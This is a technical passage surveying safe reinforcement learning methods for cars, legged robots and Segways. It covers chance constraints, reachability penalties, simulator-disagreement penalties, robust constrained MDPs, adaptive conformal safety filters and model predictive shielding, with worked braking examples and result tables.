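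The 2020 method estimates the probability directly. It simulates 8,192 eight-second runs of 80 steps each, counts the safe runs, and applies a penalty only while their share is below the target. A tiny change in an action usually leaves this count unchanged, so the count gives no direction for improving the policy. The algorithm therefore adjusts the policy to reduce a smoothed count of unsafe steps. The 2021 method instead uses a smooth approximation of the probability itself.

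Peng and colleagues compared their 2020 method with the alternatives on the car-following task, where random disturbances shift the leader's position:

| Method | Safe runs when 90% was the target | Return | Safe runs when 99.9% was the target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained actor-critic | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Earlier multiplier method | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
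| Online planning with a noise model | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
| Safety filter on an unconstrained policy | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 |

The earlier multiplier method was safe in more than 99% of runs, although 90% would have been enough, and its return was more than a third lower. Unnecessary safety accounts for roughly 7 points of that loss in this task, because the online planner was almost as safe and still scored 43.50. The other 12 or so points were probably lost to slower and noisier learning, because the earlier method had no access to the equations of motion.

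The filter also did poorly. It ended near 92% regardless of its target, and at the 90% target it got less reward than the policy trained with the noise. A filter corrects each action as it comes, while a policy trained with the noise can choose a better approach in advance.

All these percentages come from the noise model used for training. Both papers assume that the designer can describe the disturbance reasonably well. The 2021 paper states this assumption explicitly. It represents the gap between model and reality as a random term and predicts safety on the real machine only if that term is realistic.

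### A steering policy for slippery roads

Researchers have since applied multiplier training to full-size cars. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to steer around a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of about 0.3, well below the 0.5 for a wet road in the earlier examples. In the simulation, the obstacle is 40 m ahead. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 38 m to stop on this surface, so braking alone would leave a margin of only 2 m.

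Their penalty uses a *reachability value* instead of the current clearance. This value is the worst violation that the car will encounter over the next few seconds even if it steers as well as possible. On the wet road of the earlier example, a car moving at 15 m/s therefore already counts as unsafe 15 m from the obstacle, because it is too late to stop or swerve. The penalty also covers the car's stability, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still end in a spin.

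Computing this value exactly is impractical for a realistic vehicle model, so the team estimated it from data. Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car, a Changan Deepal SL03. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million training samples. In theory, the reachability value assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, but the published learning rule uses only the recorded next state, so the estimate reflects only the disturbances in those drives.

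The policy then trained in simulation with a multiplier that had proportional, integral and derivative terms. The constraint limited the expected total of the safety cost, not the probability of a violation. The team trained each of three versions with ten random seeds:

| Version | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Average steering angle (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability cost, three-term multiplier | 100% | 100% | 0.093 |
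| Current-state cost, three-term multiplier | 100% | 70% | 0.103 |
| Reachability cost, ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% | 0.115 |

Reaching the goal meant passing the obstacle and returning to the lane without leaving the road or turning too far sideways. Looking ahead made more difference than replacing the ordinary multiplier with the three-term one. The three-term multiplier may have gained only one more successful run out of ten, although training was also steadier with it.

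The real car drove at about 15 m/s on a slippery test track with its electronic stability control switched off. Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with a conventional system that plans a path and then tracks it. The learned policy reduced the car's peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s, its peak rate of turn from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second, and its largest steering angle from 11.25 to 4.96 degrees. By their measures, it also increased the margin to the obstacle by about 10% and the stability margin by about 55%.

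The road results describe one comparison case, so they don't provide a violation rate. The car was also tested at roughly the friction it had trained for, so the experiment shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real slippery road, but not what happens when the road is more slippery than expected. The reachability cost is zero wherever escape is still possible, so it doesn't reward extra safety margin.

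### Drawing the dynamics at random

To prepare a policy for different roads, a designer can vary the simulator. In *domain randomisation*, the training program draws physical parameters such as mass, tyre friction or motor strength from chosen ranges, typically at the start of each episode, and keeps them fixed until it ends. The policy usually doesn't observe the drawn values, so it has to find one way of driving that works across the range. (Policies that infer the current dynamics while driving are the subject of the next section.)

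In its standard form, the method maximises the average return and limits the average cost over all the drawn parameters, so a policy can meet the limit even if it always fails under parameters that are rare in training. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s, and the limit on the violation rate is 5%. In simulation, 4% of the roads are wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and the rest are dry, with a coefficient of 0.9. A policy that starts braking 12.7 m from the obstacle, the stopping distance on a dry road, fails only on the wet roads. Its average violation rate is 4%, which meets the limit, but on a wet road the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s every time.

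The outcome depends on the distribution from which the designer draws the friction coefficient. If every value between 0.5 and 0.9 is equally likely, a policy that uses the full 5% brakes at 22.1 m. It still fails at 0.5, but the impact speed is only about 3 m/s.

Wider or better-chosen ranges don't solve the problem if all the simulators share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions, and the more rewarding one is also more likely to lead to an unsafe state. With one choice of numbers, the limit is 55%, and that action leads to the unsafe state 55% of the time in every simulator but 60% of the time in reality. Training selects the action because it satisfies the limit in every simulator, and changing how often each simulator appears makes no difference.

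They also derive a general bound. The expected cost in the real world is at most the average cost in simulation plus a term that grows with the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. The distance counts only in situations the policy visits, so a policy can reduce its risk by avoiding situations where the simulator is unreliable.

### A penalty for disagreement between simulators

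How far the simulator is from reality is unknown before the machine has driven, so SPiDR estimates this distance from disagreement between simulators. At each training step, it runs the same action from the same state in several simulators with different parameters. It adds up the variances of the predicted next states, multiplies the sum by a weight λ, and adds the result to the safety cost, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. λ is fixed during training and is separate from the multiplier that enforces the cost limit.

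In the braking car example, full braking for a tenth of a second reduces the car's speed by 0.88 m/s on the dry road and 0.49 m/s on the wet one. The simulators' predictions therefore differ by 0.39 m/s, and the action incurs a penalty. If the car brakes at 4.9 m/s² or less, the tyres can deliver the force on both roads, so the predictions agree and the penalty is zero. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is therefore to brake more gently from farther away. At 4.9 m/s², the car needs 22.9 m to stop, the same distance it needs under full braking on the wet road.

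As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots after training policies entirely in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target among three obstacles, with a cost that grew with its energy on impact. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow walking commands without moving its joints into the outer quarter of their range. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR met the cost limits on both robots, whereas ordinary domain randomisation met them only in simulation.

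The extra caution barely reduced performance. On the race car it raised the return, because the policies trained with ordinary randomisation drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the policies trained with and without the penalty lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, whereas an existing robust method called RAMU followed the commands in only about 12% of trials. The comparison gives SPiDR an advantage, because RAMU was trained in a single simulator without randomisation.

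Two simpler remedies failed on the car. The team widened the randomisation in simulation, extending a throttle parameter's range from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the constraint. Training with a lower cost limit than the real one reduced the cost on the physical car, but not by enough, and with a limit of zero the training algorithm found no policy that satisfied it. A lower limit imposes the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

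SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in all six simulated tasks, while nominal policies and ordinary domain randomisation failed in all six. In the most informative task, a race car trained on a model without tyre forces and then drove in one that included them. No setting of the training parameters reproduces those forces, yet the penalty still helped, probably because the manoeuvres on which the simplified simulators disagreed were often ones that all of them got wrong.

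If every simulator leaves out the wind, they all make the same wrong prediction about a car in a crosswind, and the penalty is zero. As and colleagues prove that a policy is safe when the penalty is at least as large as the true gap between simulation and reality. The variance between simulators covers that gap only under further assumptions, including that reality is close to the simulated range. They also chose the penalty weight λ partly on the hardware, starting with a large value and lowering it until the safety cost came close to the limit. The first deployment may therefore be safe without real data, but the favourable balance between safety and performance relies on real trials.

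### Requiring safety under every model in a set

A stricter approach drops the average altogether. The learning problem so far is a *constrained Markov decision process*: it has states, actions, a transition model that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward to maximise, and a constraint on an expected total. The *robust* version replaces the single transition model with a set of them. The policy must satisfy the constraint under whichever model in the set is worst for it, and among such policies the best is the one with the highest worst-case return. In symbols,

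maximise over π: min over P of V₀(π, P)  subject to  min over P of V₁(π, P) ≥ d,

where π is the policy, P a transition model from the set, V₀ the expected return, V₁ an expected safety score and d its required level.

The two minima can come from different models, like the headwind and the crosswind in the car experiment. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) allow for this and prove that it can make the usual multiplier method fail.

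Their counterexample has two states, which one can think of as home and away. Each step at home earns a reward of 1, and each step away earns one point toward the constraint. An agent at home can stay there, or it can try to leave, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After one step away it always returns. The discount factor is 0.5. If the safety score has to reach 0.1, their formulas give the following values:

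| How often the agent at home tries to leave | Worst-case return | Worst-case safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.000 | 0 |
| 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Always | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The middle policy is the correct answer, but no value of λ makes a multiplier method choose it. The method looks for the policy with the highest return + λ × safety score. Never leaving has the highest total when λ is below 2.45, and always leaving does when λ is above it. At 2.45 these two tie at 2.000, but the middle policy reaches only 1.973. Training can therefore move λ back and forth across 2.45, switching the chosen policy between one that breaks the constraint and one that gives up far too much reward.

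*Strong duality* fails here, meaning that the multiplier method's best value, 1.755, is higher than any policy of this kind can achieve within the constraint. The gap comes from uncertainty about how often leaving succeeds. If the agent knew that leaving succeeded half the time, return and safety score would add up to 2 for every policy, all policies would tie at λ = 1, and there would be no gap.

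Choosing at random between two policies before each run would also close the gap. An agent that always tries to leave in 45% of runs and never tries in the others reaches exactly 1.755. In an ordinary constrained process, any such mixture has an equivalent policy that randomises at each step. But that policy depends on the transition model, so a single policy may not match the mixture across a whole set of models. The mixture may also be undesirable. For the car at the start of this section, the best mixture with a 5% limit goes round the obstacle in most drives and straight through it in about one in 28.

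### Two responses from 2025

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization works without multipliers. In each round it estimates the worst-case return and the worst-case safety scores of the current policy. If a safety score is too low, the next update improves only that score. If all are acceptable but the return has dropped below the best value recorded for an acceptable policy, the update improves the return. If everything is acceptable, the algorithm saves the policy and records its return as the new standard. (As printed, this last case leaves the policy unchanged, so a working version presumably adds a further step to raise the return.)

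The algorithm needs samples only from the nominal model to estimate the worst case. It subtracts a correction that grows with the size of the set and with how strongly the value depends on the next state.

Ma and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 4-by-6 grid with obstacles. Agents trained on a grid where every move succeeded and were tested on a slippery one. An existing algorithm that used the same switching idea without the uncertainty set learned the shortest path, which ran close to the obstacles. Ma and colleagues' algorithm learned a longer path that stayed safe when the agent slipped.

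After T rounds, the method guarantees that the shortfall in return and the remaining violation are each at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a term proportional to the width of the set of dynamics. Training can't remove the second term, which the first version of the paper omitted and Ma and colleagues added after a discussion during review. The term matters little when the set is narrow, but the reason to use a robust method is to handle a wide set, for which the guarantee allows a correspondingly large violation.

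Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the multipliers and train the transition model as an opponent. The policy takes small steps to increase reward and reduce violations, while the transition model takes small steps within its set to do the opposite. Mirror descent keeps each step small with a penalty on the distance from the previous policy or model. Chriat and Sun's learned noise has a similar role in the car experiment, but it is a single vector for all situations, while this opponent can change the transition probabilities in every state.

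With exact gradients, the error shrinks like 1/T, or exponentially if the objective includes a bonus for random actions. With gradients estimated from samples, it shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. In experiments, the method achieved better penalised returns than comparable algorithms, on average and in the worst case.

To rule out a duality gap, Bossens and Nitanda assume that, for every model in the set, some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. This rules out a gap for each model on its own, but not for the set as a whole. The two-state example meets the assumption, because always trying to leave scores at least 0.222 where 0.1 is needed, and it still has a gap. They also let the opponent choose the one model that is worst for the weighted sum of reward and constraints, which may not be the most dangerous model.

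### What the caution costs

For the braking car, the different approaches lead to different braking points. The table assumes an approach at 15 m/s and braking with all the grip the tyres have:

| Training | Braking point (m) | Impact speed at friction 0.5 (m/s) | Impact speed at friction 0.4 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road only | 12.7 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 4% wet roads, 5% limit on average | 12.7 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
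| Friction spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, 5% limit on average | 22.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Worst case over 0.5 to 0.9 | 22.9 | stops in time | 6.7 |

The worst-case policy brakes 10 m earlier than necessary on every dry road. If the set also includes ice, it has to brake 115 m before the obstacle in all weather. Many robust methods are even more cautious because they let the opponent choose a new model in every state. In a gap between two obstacles, such an opponent can choose a wind that always pushes the car toward the closer one, which a steady wind can't do. Averaging and disagreement penalties usually reduce performance less, but their protection is harder to state precisely.

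A large set can also make the constraint impossible to satisfy. If the car first detects the obstacle at 20 m, it can't stop in time from 15 m/s on the wet road under any policy. The policy would have to approach at 14 m/s or less, or at 6.3 m/s or less if the set includes ice. If the policy doesn't control the speed, a multiplier method keeps raising λ without finding an acceptable policy. With the 5% limit and η = 2, a violation rate of 100% adds 1.9 to λ at every update. Bossens and Nitanda, and As and colleagues, all assume that a suitable policy exists. If none exists, the designer has to shrink the set, relax the limit, or give the vehicle better brakes or longer-range sensors.

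A robust policy has no guarantee outside the set of dynamics it was trained on. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, just outside the range, the worst-case policy hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s, hardly slower than the policy trained on an average. If the set covers only tyre behaviour, a crosswind can cause a violation at any friction.

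## Learning the disturbance from experience and adjusting while driving

The worst-case policy in the braking example brakes 22.9 m from the obstacle on every road because its input doesn't distinguish dry roads from wet ones. With a measure of grip, a policy could wait until 12.7 m on the dry road and still stop in time on the wet one. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that more training doesn't close this gap. Suppose two environments call for different actions in the same state, and the wrong action adds a loss of at least δ. A policy that receives only the state picks the correct action for the first environment with some probability p. Its expected loss is at least (1 − p)δ in the first environment and pδ in the second, so it is at least δ/2 in one of them.

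To do better, the policy needs information about the current dynamics, which has to come from driving. Between runs, an algorithm can fit a model to everything recorded so far and correct the controller. During a run, the controller can adjust as each measurement arrives. Learning between runs allows more data and computation, but it can't respond to a road that turns slippery halfway through a run.

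### Fitting the error in dh/dt between episodes

A modelling error affects a barrier filter through a single number, the difference between the predicted and the actual dh/dt. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, learn this difference instead of the full dynamics. They write

dh/dt = (rate predicted by the model) + b(x) + a(x)·u,

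where b(x) is the part of the error that doesn't depend on the action, and a(x) is the error in the action's effect. The learning procedure, which comes from their earlier work, repeats a short cycle:

1. Drive an episode with the current filter and record the states, the actions and h.
2. Compare the observed change in h with the model's prediction, and fit estimates of b and a to the differences.
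3. Add these estimates to the predicted dh/dt in the filter's barrier condition.
4. Drive again and refit with the new data, because the corrected filter may take the vehicle to states that it hasn't visited before.

In one example, the first-order car has α = 1 per second, a steady wind pushes it toward the obstacle at 0.1 m/s, and its wheels are 10% larger than in the model. When the model predicts a dh/dt of −1 m/s, the true value is −1.2 m/s, and when it predicts −0.5 m/s, the true value is −0.65 m/s. Fitting a straight line to the two errors, −0.2 and −0.15 m/s, as a function of the predicted dh/dt gives b = −0.1 m/s and an extra 10% on every commanded speed.

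Without the correction, the car settles 9 cm inside the obstacle. At 1 m of clearance, the corrected filter limits the commanded closing speed to 0.82 m/s, and the wheels and wind raise the actual speed to exactly 1 m/s. The car then approaches the obstacle's edge without crossing it.

A real fit leaves some error. If the largest remaining error in dh/dt is δ, the guarantee is h ≥ −δ/α, so an error of 0.02 m/s could put this car 2 cm inside the obstacle. Taylor and colleagues call this property *projection-to-state safety*, a variant of input-to-state safety that measures a disturbance by its effect on h. A 1 m/s wind along the obstacle's edge is a large disturbance to the car, but it doesn't directly change h, so it doesn't loosen this bound.

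The method assumes that the error depends only on the state and the action. If the wind differs between episodes, this assumption fails and the learned correction can make the car less safe. For example, if the wind blew away from the obstacle at 0.1 m/s during training, the filter lets the car approach faster, and on a calm day the car settles 10 cm inside the safety boundary. Random gusts with a mean of zero leave no average error to learn, so the car still needs the 0.41 m margin calculated earlier.

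Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway and a real one. The simulated Segway had to stay within a metre of its starting point. The real one had to keep its tilt and tilt rate inside an ellipse around the upright position while following a command that would have tipped it over. After the training episodes, they ran each Segway once more with the learned correction and calculated the error in dh/dt along that run with and without the learned terms. The learned terms reduced the largest error in both cases, and therefore raised the guaranteed minimum of h.

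This is evidence that the model became more accurate, but it doesn't show how often the uncorrected filter would have failed. The guarantee also uses the largest error observed during the run, which the designer knows only after the run.

### Slowing down where the model is uncertain

A fitted model makes a prediction for every state, including those the vehicle has never visited. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, therefore made a robot slow down when its model's predictions were uncertain. They used a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a webcam. A neural network predicted the probability of a collision from the camera image and a planned sequence of speeds and steering angles.

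To estimate the uncertainty, they trained several copies of the network on different random resamples of the data. They also switched off random units in each copy, both in training and when making predictions. The resulting predictions tend to agree in situations that resemble the data and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The planner uses the estimate

P = L(mean + k × standard deviation),  with L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)),

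where the mean and standard deviation are those of the networks' raw outputs and k sets the degree of caution. It multiplies P by the squared speed and a fixed weight, adds the cost of missing the target speed, and picks the cheapest of 49 possible manoeuvres.

Suppose the mean output is −3 and k is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, P is 5.7%. In an unfamiliar corridor with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, P is 27%. The collision cost is then 4.7 times as high, and the car would have to slow from 1.2 m/s to 0.55 m/s to return the cost to its earlier level.

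The real car had to drive at 1.2 m/s without hitting an obstacle or the walls. Over 10 training iterations, or about 15 minutes of driving, the uncertainty-aware version had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than a version that ignored uncertainty. Both final policies avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs. Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice, so the 13% difference could easily be chance.

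Their simulated quadrotor experiment, with five random seeds per setting, is a better test because they also tried a fixed amount of caution, replacing the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but left the quadrotor far below its target speed. The uncertainty term lowered crash speeds with much less loss of performance, because it slowed the quadrotor only where the model had little data.

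Later methods also use disagreement between models, but they can apply it in simulation, where a crash does no damage. SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators during training. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) penalise it inside a dynamics model fitted to a real robot. They collected about 30 minutes of data for each condition on a 19 kg two-legged robot, adjusted the model to the data, and continued training the policy entirely inside the model.

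The penalty keeps the policy away from states where the model's prediction heads disagree. In simulation on slippery ground, a moderate penalty raised the success rate from 77.6% to 93.6%, while a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 60.4%.

On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial with a 15 kg payload and every trial on oiled ground. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and in all five on the oil. As an alternative, Dai and colleagues also trained one policy for a wide range of payloads and friction. In simulation, that policy walked on its knees to stay stable, which they counted as a failure.

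### A switching threshold that rises after errors

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a method that adjusts at every step of a run and switches between two policies. The *task policy* drives toward the goal and may ignore obstacles. (Its term for this is the "nominal policy", but "nominal" here doesn't mean trained without noise.) The *safe policy* picks the action with the highest learned safety value.

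The safety value V(x) is a network's estimate of a reachability value like the one in the slippery-road experiment, but it measures the smallest future clearance instead of the worst violation. Q(x, u) is the same estimate if the car first takes the action u. An ordinary filter of this kind executes the task policy's action if Q is at least a fixed threshold ε and otherwise switches to the safe policy. If the network overestimates safety, the filter switches too late.

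Adaptive Conformal Filtering measures these overestimates during the run. After each step, it computes

R = (1 − γ)l + γ min(l, V(x′)),

where l is the clearance before the step, x′ is the new state and γ is 0.98 in their experiments. R is a second estimate of the value that Q predicted, made with knowledge of where the car ended up. The overestimate is Q − R, or zero if Q was too low. The filter keeps a sorted list of all past overestimates and reads off a level q that only a share p_t of them should exceed. If a new overestimate is above q, the step counts as a miss, and

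p_{t+1} = p_t + η(p − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, p is the target miss rate and η is the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers p_t, so the filter reads q from higher up the list. The task policy keeps control only if

Q ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)l.

Huriot and colleagues used p = 0.2 and η = 0.05 for the Dubins car, so a miss lowers p_t by 0.04 and a correct step raises it by 0.01. In the following run, ε is 0.1 and l stays at 3, which adds 0.16 to q. The list starts with nine overestimates: 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gets steadily worse at predicting safety, perhaps because the car has driven onto a different surface.

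| Step | p_t | q | Threshold for the task policy | New overestimate | Miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.7 | yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.8 | yes |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | 0.04 | infinite | safe policy takes over | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0.05 | infinite | safe policy keeps control | 0 | no |
| 7 | 0.06 | infinite | safe policy keeps control | 0 | no |
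| 8 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 1.06 | | |

At step 5, the list of overestimates is too short to give a level that only 4% of them exceed, so the filter sets q to infinity and forces a switch. By step 8, p_t has recovered and the list has grown, so the task policy can resume, but only if its action has a predicted value of at least 1.06. A fixed filter would have kept its threshold at 0.1. At step 4, it would have accepted an action with a predicted value of 0.9, although that prediction was 0.9 too high and the true value was 0.

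### What the long-run guarantee covers

The update rule keeps the share of misses close to p over a long run, whatever the errors look like. After T steps, the share differs from p by at most

(max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + η)/(Tη),

where p₁ is the starting value of p_t. With the settings above, this is 2.8 percentage points after 600 steps but 34 points after 50 steps. The guarantee therefore allows misses in more than half of the first 50 steps, and the car may reach the obstacle within that time. Huriot and colleagues describe early violations as the feedback that makes the filter more cautious.

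The guarantee also covers a learned value instead of actual collisions. With p = 0.2, it allows the task policy to take the car to a state with V below ε on up to one step in five over the long run. The filter checks the network's prediction against a later output of the same network, so if the network fails to recognise an obstacle both before and after the step, Q and R agree and the threshold doesn't rise. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in V accompany real changes in safety, which is plausible for disturbances to speed or steering but less so for a blind spot in the camera model.

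A step with an infinite q always counts as correct, because no overestimate can exceed q. The filter can therefore meet its target miss rate by handing control to the safe policy, whether or not that policy is actually safe.

### Results against a fixed threshold

In the first experiment, a simulated Dubins car had to reach a goal five times among two obstacles. The filter saw only pictures from above. The network had trained on a car with constant speed and exact steering. In three of the four test conditions, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both by up to 100% of their normal size at every step. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each:

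| Test condition | Unsafe steps, task policy alone | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive threshold | Safe-policy steps, fixed | Safe-policy steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

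An unsafe step here is one where the learned value is below the threshold ε. The adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, and every run reached the goal all five times. But it also used the safe policy more often, for more than twice as many steps when nothing had changed since training. Raising the fixed filter's threshold would make it use the safe policy more often too. Huriot and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 as the best balance for the fixed filter but report no results for other values, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of switching earlier.

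The second experiment makes a better case for adapting. It used a car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, with fixed obstacles and movable cubes. The car again had only camera images. Each policy drove 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
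| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, p = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, p = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, p = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With p = 0.2, the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one, even though it used the safe policy slightly less, so it evidently switched at better moments. But both filters reduced the number of goals per run from almost six to about one.

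UNISafe, a 2025 method, sets an uncertainty limit before deployment and treats every state beyond it as a failure. Huriot and colleagues object that this can keep a vehicle out of unfamiliar areas that are safe. Their filter lets the vehicle in and reacts to the errors it finds there, which is less restrictive but offers no protection against the first error.

### Inferring the dynamics and starting cautiously

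Adaptive Conformal Filtering detects prediction errors but doesn't identify their cause. Han and Feng's method instead infers what kind of environment the policy is in. An *encoder* network takes recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state, the reward and the safety cost, and compresses them into a few numbers that summarise the dynamics. The policy receives this summary along with the state, so it can brake earlier on a wet road than on a dry one. Han and Feng train the encoder and policy together across 2,048 simulated environments with randomised parameters.

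At the start of a drive, the encoder has no data and its summary may describe the wrong road, so the policy starts with a high risk level. A second network predicts the whole distribution of future safety costs, not only the average. At a risk level of 0.8, the controller averages the worst 20% of outcomes, which is the CVaR from the earlier section applied to costs. If this average exceeds the limit, the controller adjusts the proposed action in small steps to lower the average. As transitions accumulate, the risk level falls and the controller averages over a larger share of the outcomes.

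The schedule comes from simulations. Han and Feng estimate how far the summary is from the truth after N transitions and multiply this distance by how sensitive the cost is to errors in the summary. If the distance is 0.5 and each unit can add 4 to the cost, the cautious mode must reduce the expected cost by at least 2. If more data shrink the distance to 0.1, a reduction of 0.4 is enough.

Han and Feng's proof holds only if the real environment lies within the training range, and it guarantees a suitable risk level only after a minimum number of transitions, which they don't specify. The guarantee may therefore not cover the start of a drive, when the car has the least information. Their estimates could also be more conservative. They use medians across the simulated environments, so about half of those environments are worse than the estimate.

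They compared the method with four others on two simulated tasks. In PointGoal2, a robot has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles and hazard zones. In the driving task, an automated car in a line of vehicles has to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, and its cost rises as the time to a possible collision falls. Training kept costs at or near the limits, 10 for PointGoal2 and 20 for driving. The policies then moved to 64 new simulated environments with dynamics partly outside the training range:

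| Method | PointGoal2 cost (limit 10) | PointGoal2 reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred dynamics, cautious start | 8.86 | 49.6 | 16.80 | 365 |
| Nominal policy | 29.62 | 91.4 | 30.98 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.92 | 83.2 | 21.58 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 43.4 | 18.53 | 280 |
| Robust training | 24.07 | 12.9 | 27.80 | 366 |

The nominal, randomised and robust policies broke the limit on both tasks, and SPiDR broke it on PointGoal2. Only the adaptive method stayed within both limits. The driving rewards varied so much between runs that the differences between methods mean little, but the differences in cost are large compared with the variation between runs, except for SPiDR's.

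The robust policy was trained against disturbances to its observations, but the test changed the dynamics, so its failure is weak evidence about methods that train against worst-case dynamics. The failure is consistent with the warning by Gu and colleagues that a policy designed for one type of disturbance may fail under another.

Most of the improvement on PointGoal2 came from inferring the dynamics. Inference without the cautious start gave an average cost of 10.12, just above the limit, compared with 35.92 for ordinary randomisation. Adding the cautious start lowered the cost to 8.86 but also reduced the reward from 54.2 to 49.6. It helped mainly early on, because without it the cost began above the limit and fell only as the encoder received more data.

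All these deployments were in simulators, so they test the response to changed parameters but not to effects that the simulator leaves out. In the driving task, for example, the tyre friction multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 in training and from 0.3 to 0.8 in the test. The encoder was therefore trained on varying friction, though not on multipliers below 0.5.

### Keeping a backup policy within reach

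A vehicle that is still learning can also rely on a *backup policy*, which brings it to a state where it can remain safely, such as a standstill. The backup must take over early enough to succeed. *Model predictive shielding* checks this by simulation before every step:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state until the vehicle comes to rest.
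3. If the whole simulated path satisfies the safety constraint, execute the proposed action. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

When the check fails, the backup is still safe because the check at the previous step covered this situation. So if a safe backup exists at the start and the model is correct, one exists at every later step.

The car approaches the obstacle at 15 m/s, with ten control updates per second and full braking as its backup. It travels 1.5 m per step and needs 12.7 m to stop on a dry road, so the shield takes over once the distance to the obstacle is below 14.2 m. This is too late on a wet road, where the car needs 22.9 m to stop. *Robust* model predictive shielding replaces the single simulated path with a set of paths that covers the possible noise and dynamics. If the friction coefficient may be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the shield uses the longest stopping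 distance and takes over below 24.4 m. If random noise has no upper limit, the designer chooses a set that contains the true path with a stated probability.

This arrangement lets the margin change with the data while the safety check stays the same. If measurements show that the friction coefficient is at least 0.7, the longest stopping distance falls to 16.4 m and the shield can intervene later, at 17.9 m. Any learned policy can propose the action, even an unreliable one, as long as the friction range is correct.

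By the earlier formula, a car on the wet road needs 15.6 m to swerve around the 4 m obstacle, about 7 m less than it needs to stop. A backup that swerves would therefore interfere less often than one that brakes, but the simulation must also show that the space beside the obstacle is free and that the car can stop afterwards.

Taylor and colleagues use a related idea in their Segway simulation, where the barrier function has no formula and a computer evaluates it by simulating a backup controller. Adaptive Conformal Filtering also switches to a backup, in this case a learned safe policy. The filter only determines when that policy is preferable to the task policy, and Huriot and colleagues don't assume that it keeps the real car safe. A shield offers a stronger guarantee but requires a model, or a range of models, that the designer trusts.

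### Data that are dangerous to collect

All of these methods need data from the conditions in which they have to work, and collecting it can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues note that their robot had to experience collisions to learn to avoid them. They made the collisions slower, which is acceptable for a model car with a bumper switch but not for a car on a public road.

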